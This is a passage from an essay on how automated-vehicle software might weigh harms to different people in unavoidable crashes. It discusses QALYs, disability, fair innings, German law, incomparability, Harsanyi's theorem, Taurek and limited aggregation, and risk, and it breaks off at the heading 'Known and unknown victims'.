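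Murray justified the age weights by arguing that children and old people depend on adults in the middle of life, so a year of illness at 25 hurts more people than a year of illness at 80. That may be true, but it concerns a person's usefulness to others. The same reasoning would give a mother of four a higher weight than a childless man, and a surgeon a higher weight than someone out of work. Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson, in a 1997 review of the DALY, found the implications of the age weights unacceptable. The Global Burden of Disease study dropped them in its 2010 edition, along with the discounting of future years, and confined the DALY to measuring lost health. Under the revised measure, a death at 20 still counts for more than a death at 80, but only because more years are lost.

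Disabled people have a different complaint about QALYs. In the table, a hospital that can save only one of the two 40-year-olds gains 40 QALYs by saving the non-disabled man and 28 by saving the disabled woman. Harris called this double jeopardy in a 1987 article, because misfortune has already left her with a disability and her disability then counts as a reason to let her die.

The charge has had legal effects. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, because the plan relied partly on survey ratings of life with various disabilities. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

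The ratings may be part of the problem. People without a disability often imagine life with it as worse than disabled people report. Better surveys could therefore raise the 0.7, perhaps to 0.9, but the hospital would still save the man every time, because 36 is less than 40.

Peter Singer and colleagues defended QALYs in 1995 by asking what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be disabled. They argued that a self-interested person in that position would want the hospital to produce as many good years as possible. The argument assumes that this person already accepts QALY quality-of-life ratings as a measure of how much she would want to be rescued. Someone who expected to want to live just as much if she used a wheelchair would have no reason to give up half her chance of rescue for a slightly better average outcome.

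If we fixed this by rating every life at 1, curing or preventing a disability would count as no gain, and disabled patients would lose any claim to treatment that improves their lives. Health economists call this the QALY trap. To avoid it, Erik Nord and colleagues proposed in 1999 that each year a treatment adds should count in full, as long as the patient would prefer it to being dead, and that improvements to a patient's life should count as before. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses drug prices, now reports a similar figure beside the QALY. This figure rates every added year at 0.851, roughly the average for the general population, whatever the patient's disability.

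For road crashes, this gives a result that many people would want. Paralysing someone counts as a serious harm, and killing someone who is already paralysed counts as much as killing anyone else of the same age. But the measure can give different totals for the same outcome. Suppose one treatment saves the disabled woman's life and a second then cures her disability. The first counts for 40 years and the second for 40 × 0.3 = 12, a total of 52. A single treatment that did both would count for only 40, although she would end up in the same state. If patients prefer both to death, the measure also gives the same value to a drug that provides ten healthy years and one that provides ten years of constant pain, although patients choosing between the drugs would certainly distinguish them.

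These are real defects in a tool for comparing medicines, but they matter less in a car, which has to choose whom to protect and does not treat patients. Even there, equal-value life years address only the objection about disability, and only partly, because a person whose disability shortens her life still scores lower. The 80-year-old also still scores lower.

### Whether the old have had their share

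QALYs favour the young because they have longer to live, whereas the fair innings argument favours them because they have lived less. (An innings is a batsman's turn in cricket.) Harris sets out the argument in *The Value of Life* without fully endorsing it. He imagines a span, such as 70 years, that counts as a reasonable share of life. Someone who dies after reaching it has had her share, though her death is still a misfortune, while anyone who dies earlier has missed out on something that others got.

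Suppose the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old both have an illness that will kill them in five years. Saving either would gain about the same number of QALYs, but the fair innings argument still favours saving the 20-year-old, who would die at 25, while the 80-year-old would live to 85. Many people share this intuition, and surveys about crashes find a clear preference for saving the young.

The economist Alan Williams turned the argument into a system of weights in 1997. He replaced the cut-off with a gradual scale and measured a person's innings in quality-adjusted years over a lifetime. Health gains would count for more the further someone was likely to fall short of a fair total. Of the two 40-year-olds, the woman disabled from birth has had less good health than the man, so her future years get a higher weight, which may make up for their lower rating.

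Norman Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that age can be treated differently from race or disability because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. If a society keeps a policy that favours the young for long enough, each person has priority early in life and loses it later, so the policy treats people alike over their whole lives. A policy that favours one race favours the same people all their lives. Daniels's argument is good, but people who are already 80 when carmakers adopt a policy favouring the young would have lower priority in old age without having had higher priority in youth.

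Critics have attacked the idea of a fair innings itself. With a cut-off at 70, a person of 69 has a strong claim and a person of 71 a weak one, while a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old have equal claims. Williams's gradual scale avoids this jump, but it would give a year of a man's life a higher weight than a year of a woman's, because women live longer on average and men are more likely to fall short of a fair innings. Williams acknowledged this, but others may take it as a sign that something is wrong with the method. It is also unclear whether a fair share of life should be measured only in years or also by how good those years were. An 80-year-old who spent fifty years in a labour camp has had a long life but not a good one, and neither a hospital nor a car can assess how well someone has lived.

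Even if it is right to favour younger patients in a hospital because older ones have already had a fair share of life, the same argument may not apply on the road. When two patients need the same ventilator, they are competing for a scarce resource, and it makes sense to consider who has already had more life. An 80-year-old on the sidewalk needs only that the car not be steered into her, and having had a fair share of life does not remove her protection against being killed. The argument is more plausible when two pedestrians are already in the car's path and the car can avoid only one.

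### Rules that forbid weighting people

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has rejected weighting lives by how much time people have left. A statute of January 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use as a weapon against people on the ground. The court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) held that this violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The court also found that the federal government had no power to pass such a law, according to its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

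The government's supporters argued that shooting down a hijacked plane could save thousands of people and would take only minutes from passengers who were about to die anyway. The court answered that human life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. It also held that a state which kills passengers to save others treats them as mere objects, which is close to Kant's objection to treating people as though they had a price. DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006) reports that the court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, called the protection of dignity "strict". On this view, dignity rules out the calculation altogether rather than counting as a very large weight within it.

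The judgment may not carry over to cars. The court was deciding whether the state may deliberately kill innocent people who would otherwise have lived at least a few minutes longer, whereas a car whose brakes have failed may be unable to avoid harming someone. The judgment shows that, in German constitutional law, how long people have left to live cannot justify killing them, but it doesn't settle what software should do when every available path would harm someone.

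In 2017 the German ethics commission on automated driving issued rules that put people ahead of both animals and property. When the choice is between people, its ninth rule prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. It adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which raises the separate problem of saving the greater number. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, summarise the commission as prohibiting any logic about which specific road users to harm. The rule is narrower than that, because it leaves room for software that minimises injuries, and such software will sometimes have to choose a path with a particular person on it.

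Parliament made part of this binding in 2021, when it put the ban on weighting by personal features into section 1e of the road traffic act. In the formula, this means every person has the same weight when lives are at stake. The ban covers only danger to life, so it leaves open whether software could treat a broken hip in an 80-year-old as worse than one in a 20-year-old.

It also leaves open how software may use the probability term. Old people are more fragile. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old pedestrian, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or an 80-year-old, who would have a 40% chance.

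| Pedestrian hit | Expected deaths | Expected years lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 0.1 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| 80-year-old | 0.4 | 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 |

If every life has equal weight, the car should hit the 20-year-old, who is more likely to survive. If the weights count the years of life each person has left, it should hit the 80-year-old. The statute clearly excludes counting years. But a car that hits the 20-year-old also uses age, to predict who would survive, and it is unclear whether that amounts to weighting by a personal feature. Software that ignored fragility would treat the two pedestrians the same, so it might as well choose at random. On these figures, choosing at random would kill 25 people in every hundred such crashes, while always hitting the younger pedestrian would kill ten. The 20-year-olds killed might reasonably object that the law was supposed to protect them from being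 singled out.

Equal weights in each decision do not guarantee equal risks over many decisions, either. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet of automated vehicles that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. A fault in how the software recognises buses could cause this even if the code never referred to age and gave every child the same weight as every adult.

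## Comparing and adding harms to different people

Giving every person the same weight does not settle whether a car should blind one pedestrian or paralyse another, or how many broken wrists are as bad as a death. A harm-weighting scheme settles such questions by putting all harms on one scale and adding them up. Some philosophers doubt that all harms can be measured on one scale, and others doubt that harms to different people can be added together.

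### Harms without an exact ranking

Suppose a car must either blind one stranger or leave another unable to walk. Many people would say that neither outcome is worse. Now suppose the blinded stranger would also get a bruised knee. If the two outcomes had been equally bad, the bruise would make blinding the worse outcome, and the car ought to paralyse the other stranger instead. But it is hard to believe that a bruise could determine which stranger the car should injure.

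Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this kind of reasoning the small-improvement argument and traces it to Ronald de Sousa. It applies to any options A and B that we compare in some respect:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or exactly as good as B.

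If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which premise 3 denies. Chang's example is a choice between careers in law and philosophy. An extra $1,000 makes the legal career better, but not necessarily better than the philosophical one.

The formula allows no such cases. If a dog's weight is 0.005 and a serious injury to the person counts as 0.105 of a death, the car must spare the dog when the risk of injury is 4.7% and kill it when the risk is 4.8%. Someone who finds the choice hard at 4.8% will probably find it just as hard at 4.7%.

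One reply is that every pair of options has an exact ranking, and in hard cases we just don't know it. Chang answers with a person who tastes a coffee and a tea and likes neither better. She likes a slightly more fragrant tea better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant and is the authority on her own tastes, so there seems to be no exact ranking that she doesn't know. This is convincing for drinks, but nobody has the same authority over whether one stranger's blindness is worse than another's paralysis.

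Chang's other example is closer to decisions on the road. A hiring committee studies the work of two philosophers at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who calls it a mistake must explain why careful people keep making it. But a committee might easily confuse "neither is better" with "we cannot tell which is better", even after careful study.

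John Broome and others think hard cases arise because "better" is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* compares it to "bald", which has borderline cases that no count of hairs would resolve. On this view, it is neither true nor false that the blinding is worse, whereas if the two harms are incomparable, it is false. Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, but his argument relies on a principle that has attracted many counterexamples. A simpler argument for his view is that everyone already accepts that words are vague, so hard cases give us no reason to believe in anything more mysterious. Chang thinks some hard cases involve a fourth relation, being "on a par", in which two things are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

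A programmer can leave most of this dispute to philosophers. If the ranking is unknown, more thought might uncover it, and if it is vague, somebody could stipulate a cut-off, as the law does for adulthood. But on any of these views, nobody can currently defend a weight to three decimal places.

Incomparability is also easy to confuse with the feeling that nothing could make up for a loss. The encyclopedia, following James Griffin, gives the example of someone who clearly prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and gets two scoops of vanilla, but still misses the chocolate. So even if Kant is right that no person can replace another, one outcome can still be worse than another.

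### A range of weights

If comparison is incomplete, a scheme can use a range of weights instead of a single one. Suppose we can say only that a dog's weight lies between 0.001 and 0.02. Then one option is worse than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. With the official US severity fractions and a 5% risk, this rule gives the following results.

| Possible injury | The dog's weight must exceed | Result |
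|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.00015 | Spare the dog |
| Moderate | 0.00235 | No ranking |
| Serious | 0.00525 | No ranking |
| Severe | 0.0133 | No ranking |
| Critical | 0.02965 | Protect the person |
| Unsurvivable | 0.05 | Protect the person |

This is a partial ranking and, consistent with the small-improvement argument, a slight improvement to one option leaves the options unranked. Cutting the risk of a serious injury from 5% to 4.9% lowers the threshold from 0.00525 to about 0.00515, which is still inside the range.

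The car still has to act when neither option is ranked above the other. According to a rule that the encyclopedia attributes to Amartya Sen, a choice is justified as long as no alternative is better. This would let the car choose either option in the unranked cases, but a series of such choices can go badly. For example, a car might spare one dog at a 10% risk of seriously injuring someone, and later kill another dog to avoid a 2% risk of the same injury. The thresholds are 0.0105 and 0.0021, so the rule permits both choices. But if the car had done the opposite each time, one dog would still have died and people would have faced a 2% risk instead of a 10% one.

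A manufacturer therefore has a good reason to pick one weight from the range and stick to it, even if no weight is uniquely correct. Chang similarly holds that when two options in a personal choice are on a par, someone can create a reason to keep choosing one of them by committing herself to it. Two manufacturers could still commit themselves to different weights, such as 0.002 and 0.015, without either making a mistake.

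### What a forced choice reveals

An economist might reply that incomparability makes no practical difference, because whatever the car does reveals a weight. If it kills the dog to avoid a 5% risk of a serious injury, that choice implies that the dog is worth at most 0.00525 of a person. Knowing this can be useful, because a company that denies putting any number on dogs may be surprised by the one its braking rules imply. If different rules imply very different numbers, the company could probably protect both dogs and people better by making the rules more consistent.

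However, one choice sets only an upper or lower limit on the weight and reveals little about the reasons behind it. A designer who tossed a coin because they thought neither outcome worse could end up with the same limit as a designer who hates dogs. Joseph Raz gives the example of someone who indignantly refuses an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. We could infer that they value the month together more than the money, but Raz thinks they reject the idea of exchanging companionship for money.

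The weight implied by the car's choice also cannot justify that choice. If killing the dog justified a low weight, sparing it would have justified a high one, and either choice would have been right. So a weight needs a justification that doesn't depend on what the car did.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The best-known argument for adding up benefits and harms to different people is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three conditions:

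1. Each person's preferences between risky options satisfy the axioms of expected utility. That is, the person can rank all the options consistently, and we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the person always prefers the option with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
2. The ranking of options from society's point of view satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, society is indifferent too.

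Harsanyi proved that social value must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

social value = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Adding a constant never changes the ranking. If society prefers an option whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, the weights can all be positive.

An example with two people, Ann and Ben, shows where the addition comes from. Society must choose between two gambles, and a coin toss decides who dies.

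| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ann and Ben both die | Nobody dies |
| Gamble 2 | Only Ann dies | Only Ben dies |

Ann has a 50% chance of dying either way, and so does Ben. If each cares only about their own survival, both are indifferent, and society must be indifferent too. Let the badness of nobody dying be zero. By the second condition, society judges each gamble by its average badness, so

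½ × badness of both deaths = ½ × badness of Ann's death + ½ × badness of Ben's death

Doubling both sides shows that the badness of two deaths is exactly the sum of the badness of each. This follows even though none of the conditions mentions adding harms.

One can resist the theorem's conclusion by rejecting one of its conditions. Peter Diamond rejected the second because it leaves no room for fairness in how a risk is shared. Anyone persuaded by the small-improvement argument will also reject it, because it requires society to rank every pair of options. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon showed in 2015 that a version of the theorem holds without complete rankings. This version yields a set of weighted sums instead of one, much like the range of weights for the dog.

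The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A society that counted Ann's utility a hundred times as much as Ben's would satisfy every condition. The weights also depend on the units of utility, because doubling all of Ann's utilities and halving her weight changes nothing. To say that Ann and Ben count equally, we need some way to compare her utilities with his, and their preferences alone don't provide one. Beckers and colleagues note that simply summing harms also relies on such a comparison, because it assumes that a harm of 1 to one person is the same as a harm of 1 to another. Harsanyi favoured equal weights, but he needed a separate argument for them, based on how an impartial observer would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

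Amartya Sen objected that these utilities represent preferences between gambles and may not measure how well off people are. If they don't, the theorem may not be about harm. The theorem also doesn't settle whose utilities should be included in the sum. Dogs have preferences, but hardly a complete ranking of gambles, so someone would have to invent the dog's utilities as well as its weight.

### Whether numbers count

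Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, rejects adding harms to different people even when all the harms are deaths. In his example, six people need a drug to survive. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think we should save the five. Taurek thinks we may save them but don't have to, and he would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

Taurek argues partly that a loss is always a loss to somebody. Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would lose five. Likewise, many people's minor headaches do "not add up to anyone's experiencing a migraine". *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) accepts that no individual's loss grows when more people suffer it, but challenges the conclusion that the additional people's losses count for nothing. Derek Parfit had similarly replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that a thousand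 headaches can involve more suffering than one, even if nobody feels the total. He also thought that equal concern for each person supports saving the five, because more people count for more if each of them counts.

Taurek also argues from what David could do if he owned the drug. David would be allowed to keep it and let the five die, so Taurek thinks a stranger who gives it to David does nothing wrong either. Parfit examines the same reasoning in a case where we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. If the choice belonged to the second stranger, he would be allowed to save his arm. Taurek adds that we ought to do whatever he ought to do, and concludes that we have no duty to save the life. That added claim is the weak point, because he would lose his own arm by saving the life, while we would lose nothing, so we don't have his excuse. A carmaker is in our position,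 except perhaps towards its own customers.

Frances Kamm offered a way to make numbers count without adding up people's claims. Suppose we can save either Ann or both Ben and Carl. Ann's claim balances Ben's, because each has a life at stake, and Carl's claim then breaks the tie in favour of saving Ben and Carl. If we tossed a coin instead, we would be doing the same as if Carl were not there, as though his life made no difference. Michael Otsuka objected that Carl's claim breaks the tie only in combination with Ben's, since on its own it would only balance Ann's. Kamm's defenders can accept this and still insist that Carl's presence must make some difference.

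However, her argument supports much less than the formula requires. It implies that a car should hit one person instead of two when the injuries are equal, but it doesn't establish how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we have to choose between saving the most people and giving everyone an equal chance. One possible compromise is a lottery that gives the five a 5/6 chance and David a 1/6 chance. But fairer chances would mean many more deaths. If a fleet of cars faced David's case 600 times, always saving the five would result in 600 deaths, the weighted lottery in about 1,000 and a coin toss in about 1,800.

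### How many headaches outweigh a death

Someone who would save the five may still dislike the implication that small harms to enough people can outweigh a severe harm to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that heavy equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks that we should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

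No scheme with fixed positive weights can agree. If a death counts as 1 and a headache as *h*, then *N* headaches outweigh the death when

*N* × *h* > 1, or *N* > 1/*h*

Suppose a mild headache takes away a tenth of one day's health, and a 20-year-old who dies loses 60 healthy years, or 21,900 days. The death is then as bad as 219,000 headaches, and 219,001 headaches are worse. As with the dogs, a smaller *h* only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death.

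Some philosophers accept this result. Alastair Norcross does so partly because people reasonably run small risks of death to buy headache pills. But when Oregon officials drew up a cost-effectiveness ranking for Medicaid in 1990, they caused public outrage by putting capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis (Voorhoeve 2015, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*).

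Anyone who wants to avoid the result has three main options:

- **Zero weight.** Headaches don't count at all. But then a scheme would see no reason to prevent a million of them even when this cost nothing.
- **Lexical priority.** Headaches count, but only to break ties between options that are equally good at preventing deaths. The trouble comes with more serious injuries. If death has lexical priority over everything else, we must save one life even if a million people end up paraplegic.
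- **Limited aggregation.** Smaller harms can add up against a larger one, but only if they are close enough to it in size. Paraplegia can then outweigh a death if there are enough cases, and headaches never can. Someone could hold a similar view about dogs, whose deaths might add up against a person's broken leg but never against a person's death.

Limited aggregation is popular among people who have thought about the question. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. Respondents judged whether any number of cases of paraplegia, or of mild headaches, should take priority over saving one young adult's life.

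| Could enough cases outweigh one life? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Paraplegia yes, headaches no | 63.9% |
| Neither | 31.2% |
| Both | 4.1% |
| Headaches yes, paraplegia no | 0.8% |

Only the 4.1% gave the answers that a scheme with fixed positive weights requires. The sample was far from representative, and Voorhoeve thinks it probably contained too many people interested in the topic.

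### Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation

The most precise statement of the view comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, which calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
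4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough in comparison with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking when people may put their own interests first. Suppose you have enough money either to prevent your paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. You may save yourself, so your claim is relevant to the stranger's. You may not let the stranger die to spare yourself a headache, so a headache is irrelevant. Voorhoeve applies this test only to outcomes that are certain and to public help with naturally occurring harms. It might give different answers on the road, because you may spend your money on avoiding paraplegia while a stranger dies, but you may not run the stranger over to avoid it.

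Daniel Hausman objects that few people protest when public health systems spend money on minor ailments, although the money could save lives. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments occasionally turn into serious ones, as when a cold leads to a dangerous lung infection. People may also be willing to pay more for a system that covers minor ailments, in which case treating those ailments takes nothing from anyone who is dying.

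Under limited aggregation, a headache has zero weight in the formula when a life is at stake, but a positive weight when it is compared with a toothache. This abandons the assumption that a harm has the same weight in every situation.

A chain of slightly smaller harms challenges this. Suppose that preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia is more important than preventing one death, and that saving a billion people from losing a finger is more important than preventing the thousand cases of paraplegia. A few more such steps lead to headaches. If "more important than" carries over from step to step, preventing enough headaches is more important than saving a life. Voorhoeve accepts each step but denies that the relation carries over. On his view, losing a finger is relevant when weighed against paraplegia but not against death, so we should save one life rather than any number of fingers.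 The choices between pairs of options therefore go in a circle.

Under Voorhoeve's principle, we should prevent the paraplegia when all three options are available, because a life is at stake and the fingers no longer count. If we could not save the life, we should save the fingers instead. So an option we don't take changes our choice between the other two. If driving software followed this principle, a newly opened gap on the left could change whether the car brakes or swerves right, even though the car never uses the gap.

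Voorhoeve defends this with an example about a promise. You have a spare room and may either live alone or take in an asylum seeker. Then an old friend, to whom you once promised the room, asks to stay. You may not break your promise just to live alone, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. The friend's request therefore rules out living alone, even if you never take the friend in. The example makes the software's behaviour seem less absurd, although engineers could no longer test the software by presenting two options at a time.

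One could also break the chain by saying that some neighbouring harms in it are incomparable or on a par. The steps would then not all be true, and the ranking would not be circular. But this works only if the two harms stay unranked however many people suffer the smaller one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang thinks that parity rarely persists like this, although it might in long chains.

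### Groups with mixed injuries

In the examples so far, everyone on the same side has the same injury, but a real crash can involve a minibus with one passenger who would die and nine who would be bruised. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) shows that Voorhoeve's fourth clause is ambiguous in such cases, because the "strongest competing claim" could be the strongest on the other side or the strongest in the whole situation.

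Tomlin assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh a death, that ten mild impairments outweigh a severe one, and that mild impairments are irrelevant to death. Suppose we decide whether each claim counts by comparing it with the strongest claim on the other side. If we can either save one person's life or spare ten people severe impairment, we should help the ten, but only just. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. The one who joins the dying person counts, because the strongest opposing claim is a severe impairment, but the billion don't, because the strongest claim opposing theirs is a death. We should therefore switch to helping the dying person and the one facing mild impairment, which is very hard to believe.

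Comparing every claim with the strongest one in the whole situation treats the newcomers alike, but it can require abandoning a group because another person in need joins it. Suppose a lifeboat is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairment instead of ten people elsewhere from severe impairment. The crew then learns that a dying person has joined the hundred. Because a life is now at stake, the hundred mild impairments no longer count, and the claims of the ten together outweigh the dying person's. The crew must therefore turn the boat around and save the ten.

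Tomlin considers two more rules, finds similar problems with both, and suspects that no rule can avoid them all. Mann's *The relevance view* defends limited aggregation against this criticism, but the lifeboat case shows at least that the clause needs more work before anyone could program it.

Joe Horton raised a related problem in 2018. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024), Hart presents it through four simple choices, assuming that losing a limb is relevant to death but losing a finger is not.

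| We can prevent | Limited aggregation favours preventing |
|---|---|
| 1 death or 5 lost limbs | The lost limbs |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 1,000 lost fingers | The lost fingers |
| 1 death or 1,000 lost fingers | The death |
| 100 cases of paraplegia or 5 lost limbs | The paraplegia |

In the combined case, the death and the paraplegia are on one side and the limbs and fingers are on the other. Judging by the top half of the table, we should save the limbs and fingers. Judging by the bottom half, which contains exactly the same people, we should save the life and prevent the paraplegia. Whatever a limited aggregationist decides about the combined case will contradict one half of the table.

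Hart accepts this but argues that it is not so bad, because claims can affect one another when we combine them, just as a football team with the better player in every position can lose to a team that plays well together. Hart proposes matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The lost limbs then balance some of the paraplegia, nothing is left to outweigh the death, and the fingers are irrelevant, so we should save the life and prevent the paraplegia. This rule also avoids a worse result. Suppose one hospital ward has a dying patient and another has a thousand patients who will each lose a finger. A hundred patients about to lose a limb then join the first ward, and five join the second. Under some matching rules, the five limbs would cancel out the death, the fingers would outweigh the hundred limbs, and the hospital would switch to helping the second ward, even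 though far more of the new patients joined the first.

Horton also imagines two pairs of buttons, one for each choice in the top half of the table. If combined choices follow different rules from separate ones, what you ought to do could depend on whether your arms are long enough to press both buttons at once. Hart answers that arm length is irrelevant, and that two choices count as one only if making the first restricts the second. Whether two choices in software count as one would then depend on the software's design. If one setting controlled both kinds of emergency, the engineers would have to save the life and prevent the paraplegia, but with two separate settings they should save the limbs and fingers. It is odd that the way settings are arranged could affect which people a car ought to save.

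Horton later raised another problem, about series of risky decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same conflict arises without risk, and replies that it depends on doubtful principles about choice over time.

### A penalty for concentrating harm

Beckers and colleagues keep the sum and add a penalty when a group bears too much of the harm:

score = sum of everyone's harm + α, if the average harm in some listed group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than β

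Here α is the penalty and β is the margin. A listed group can be as small as one person, so Beckers and colleagues suggest that the penalty could explain why one death seems worse than any number of headaches.

Suppose α is 100, β is 0.5, every individual counts as a group, and each headache is 0.000005 of a death. In a large country, a policy that kills one person scores 101, because that person suffers far more than the average. Giving ten million people a headache scores only 50, because none of them suffers far more than the average, so the scheme ranks the headaches as less harmful. But more than 20.2 million headaches would still outweigh the death.

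One can instead make α so large that a policy that overburdens nobody always beats one that overburdens somebody, as Beckers and colleagues point out. But this creates a new problem, because the penalty depends on how far a person's harm is from the average. Suppose an accident in a town of 1,000 people harms every resident half as much as death would. It scores 500, with no penalty, because everyone suffers equally. An accident that kills one resident and hurts nobody else scores 1 + α. With a large enough α, the scheme ranks the single death as worse than severe injury to the whole town.

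The penalty also doesn't change the ranking when every option overburdens someone, because α is added to every score. If one option kills two people, and the other kills one and gives 300,000 people a headache, the scores are 2 + α and 2.5 + α. The scheme therefore ranks the first option as better, even though a second person dies to prevent headaches.

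## Whether the probability of injury should count

The headaches and deaths in the previous examples were certain, but harm on the road rarely is. Lazar remarks in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that it would be absurd to give a very low probability of killing someone on a drive to the shops as much weight as a certain death. So probability has to count somehow, but it is less clear that a harm should count in exact proportion to its probability, as the formula assumes.

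### Why multiply by the probability?

The best argument for multiplying a harm by its probability is that when one rule decides many cases, other weightings can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose software counts a 5% risk of death as though it were 3%. It would expose 30 people to a 5% risk each to save one person from certain death, because 30 × 0.03 is 0.9. But 30 × 0.05 is 1.5, so if the software made this choice a hundred times, about 150 people would die to save 100. If it counted the 5% as 8% instead, it would let one person die to spare 15 people a 5% risk each, because 15 × 0.08 is 1.2, even though that risk would kill an average of only 0.75 people.

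This argument assumes that the number of deaths is what matters, and it is less convincing for a choice made only once. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, compare a one-half chance that one person dies with a one-third chance that two people die. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.5 and about 0.67, so the first option is better by the formula. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid any death would choose the second, and Krügel and Uhl point out that even a utilitarian need not use expected values.

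The expected number of deaths is 1 whether one person is certain to die or 1,000 people each face a 0.1% risk of death, but the 1,000 risks could be related in several ways.

| What happens | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| One particular person dies | 1 | 0% |
| A lottery picks one of 1,000 people to die | 1 | 0% |
| Each of 1,000 people runs a separate 0.1% risk | 1 | 37% |
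| There is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 die together | 1 | 99.9% |

With equal weights, a harm-weighting scheme gives all four a score of 1, but many people would not judge them equally bad. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, cite psychological research on the identifiable victim effect, our tendency to find it especially troubling when all the risk falls on one known person. People disagree about whether this reaction reflects a morally relevant difference that the formula leaves out.

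### Judging by prospects or by results

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) argues that the probability of injury should count. Frick is a contractualist, so he thinks an act is right only if one can justify it to each person separately. Contractualists compare the strongest complaint any individual would have against each option, and they don't add up complaints. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains Frick's view using Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

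| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed |
| 2 | Each child has a separate 0.1% chance of dying and is otherwise unharmed |
| 3 | 999,000 children are unharmed, and 1,000 children whose names we know die |

Frick holds the ex ante view that the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone acts. On this view, a child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death, so Vaccine 2 is better than Vaccine 1. Vaccine 3 is the worst because each of the 1,000 known children has a complaint against certain death.

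On the ex post view, which T. M. Scanlon originally held, the strength of a complaint depends on how things turn out. Vaccine 2 is virtually certain to kill some children, whoever they are, and their complaint will be stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg, so on this view we should choose Vaccine 1.

A harm-weighting scheme matches neither position. If paralysis in one leg is a fifth as bad as death, Vaccine 1 has a harm score of 200,000 and the other two have scores of 1,000 each. The scheme ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1, as Frick does, but ranks Vaccines 2 and 3 equally.

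Frick's main argument starts from what we would choose for a single child, Ann, if we cared only about her. Rüger gives full health a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to Ann and Vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so we would choose Vaccine 2 for her. The same reasoning applies to each of the other children. If we choose Vaccine 2, we can tell every family, whatever happens, that we did what was best for their child given what we knew, which we couldn't tell any family if we chose Vaccine 1.

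This is a serious objection to the ex post view, and it applies well beyond vaccines. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles against aggregation work only in a few unusual cases and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary activities that carry some risk. Building a new road, for example, will almost certainly lead to someone's death.

Francis (2024) finds this persuasive but not decisive, and also raises objections to the ex ante view in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Francis points out that once we have given the vaccine, we will see that it was not in the interests of the children it failed. One might hold that what was actually good for them matters more than what looked good for them beforehand.

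### Known and unknown victims

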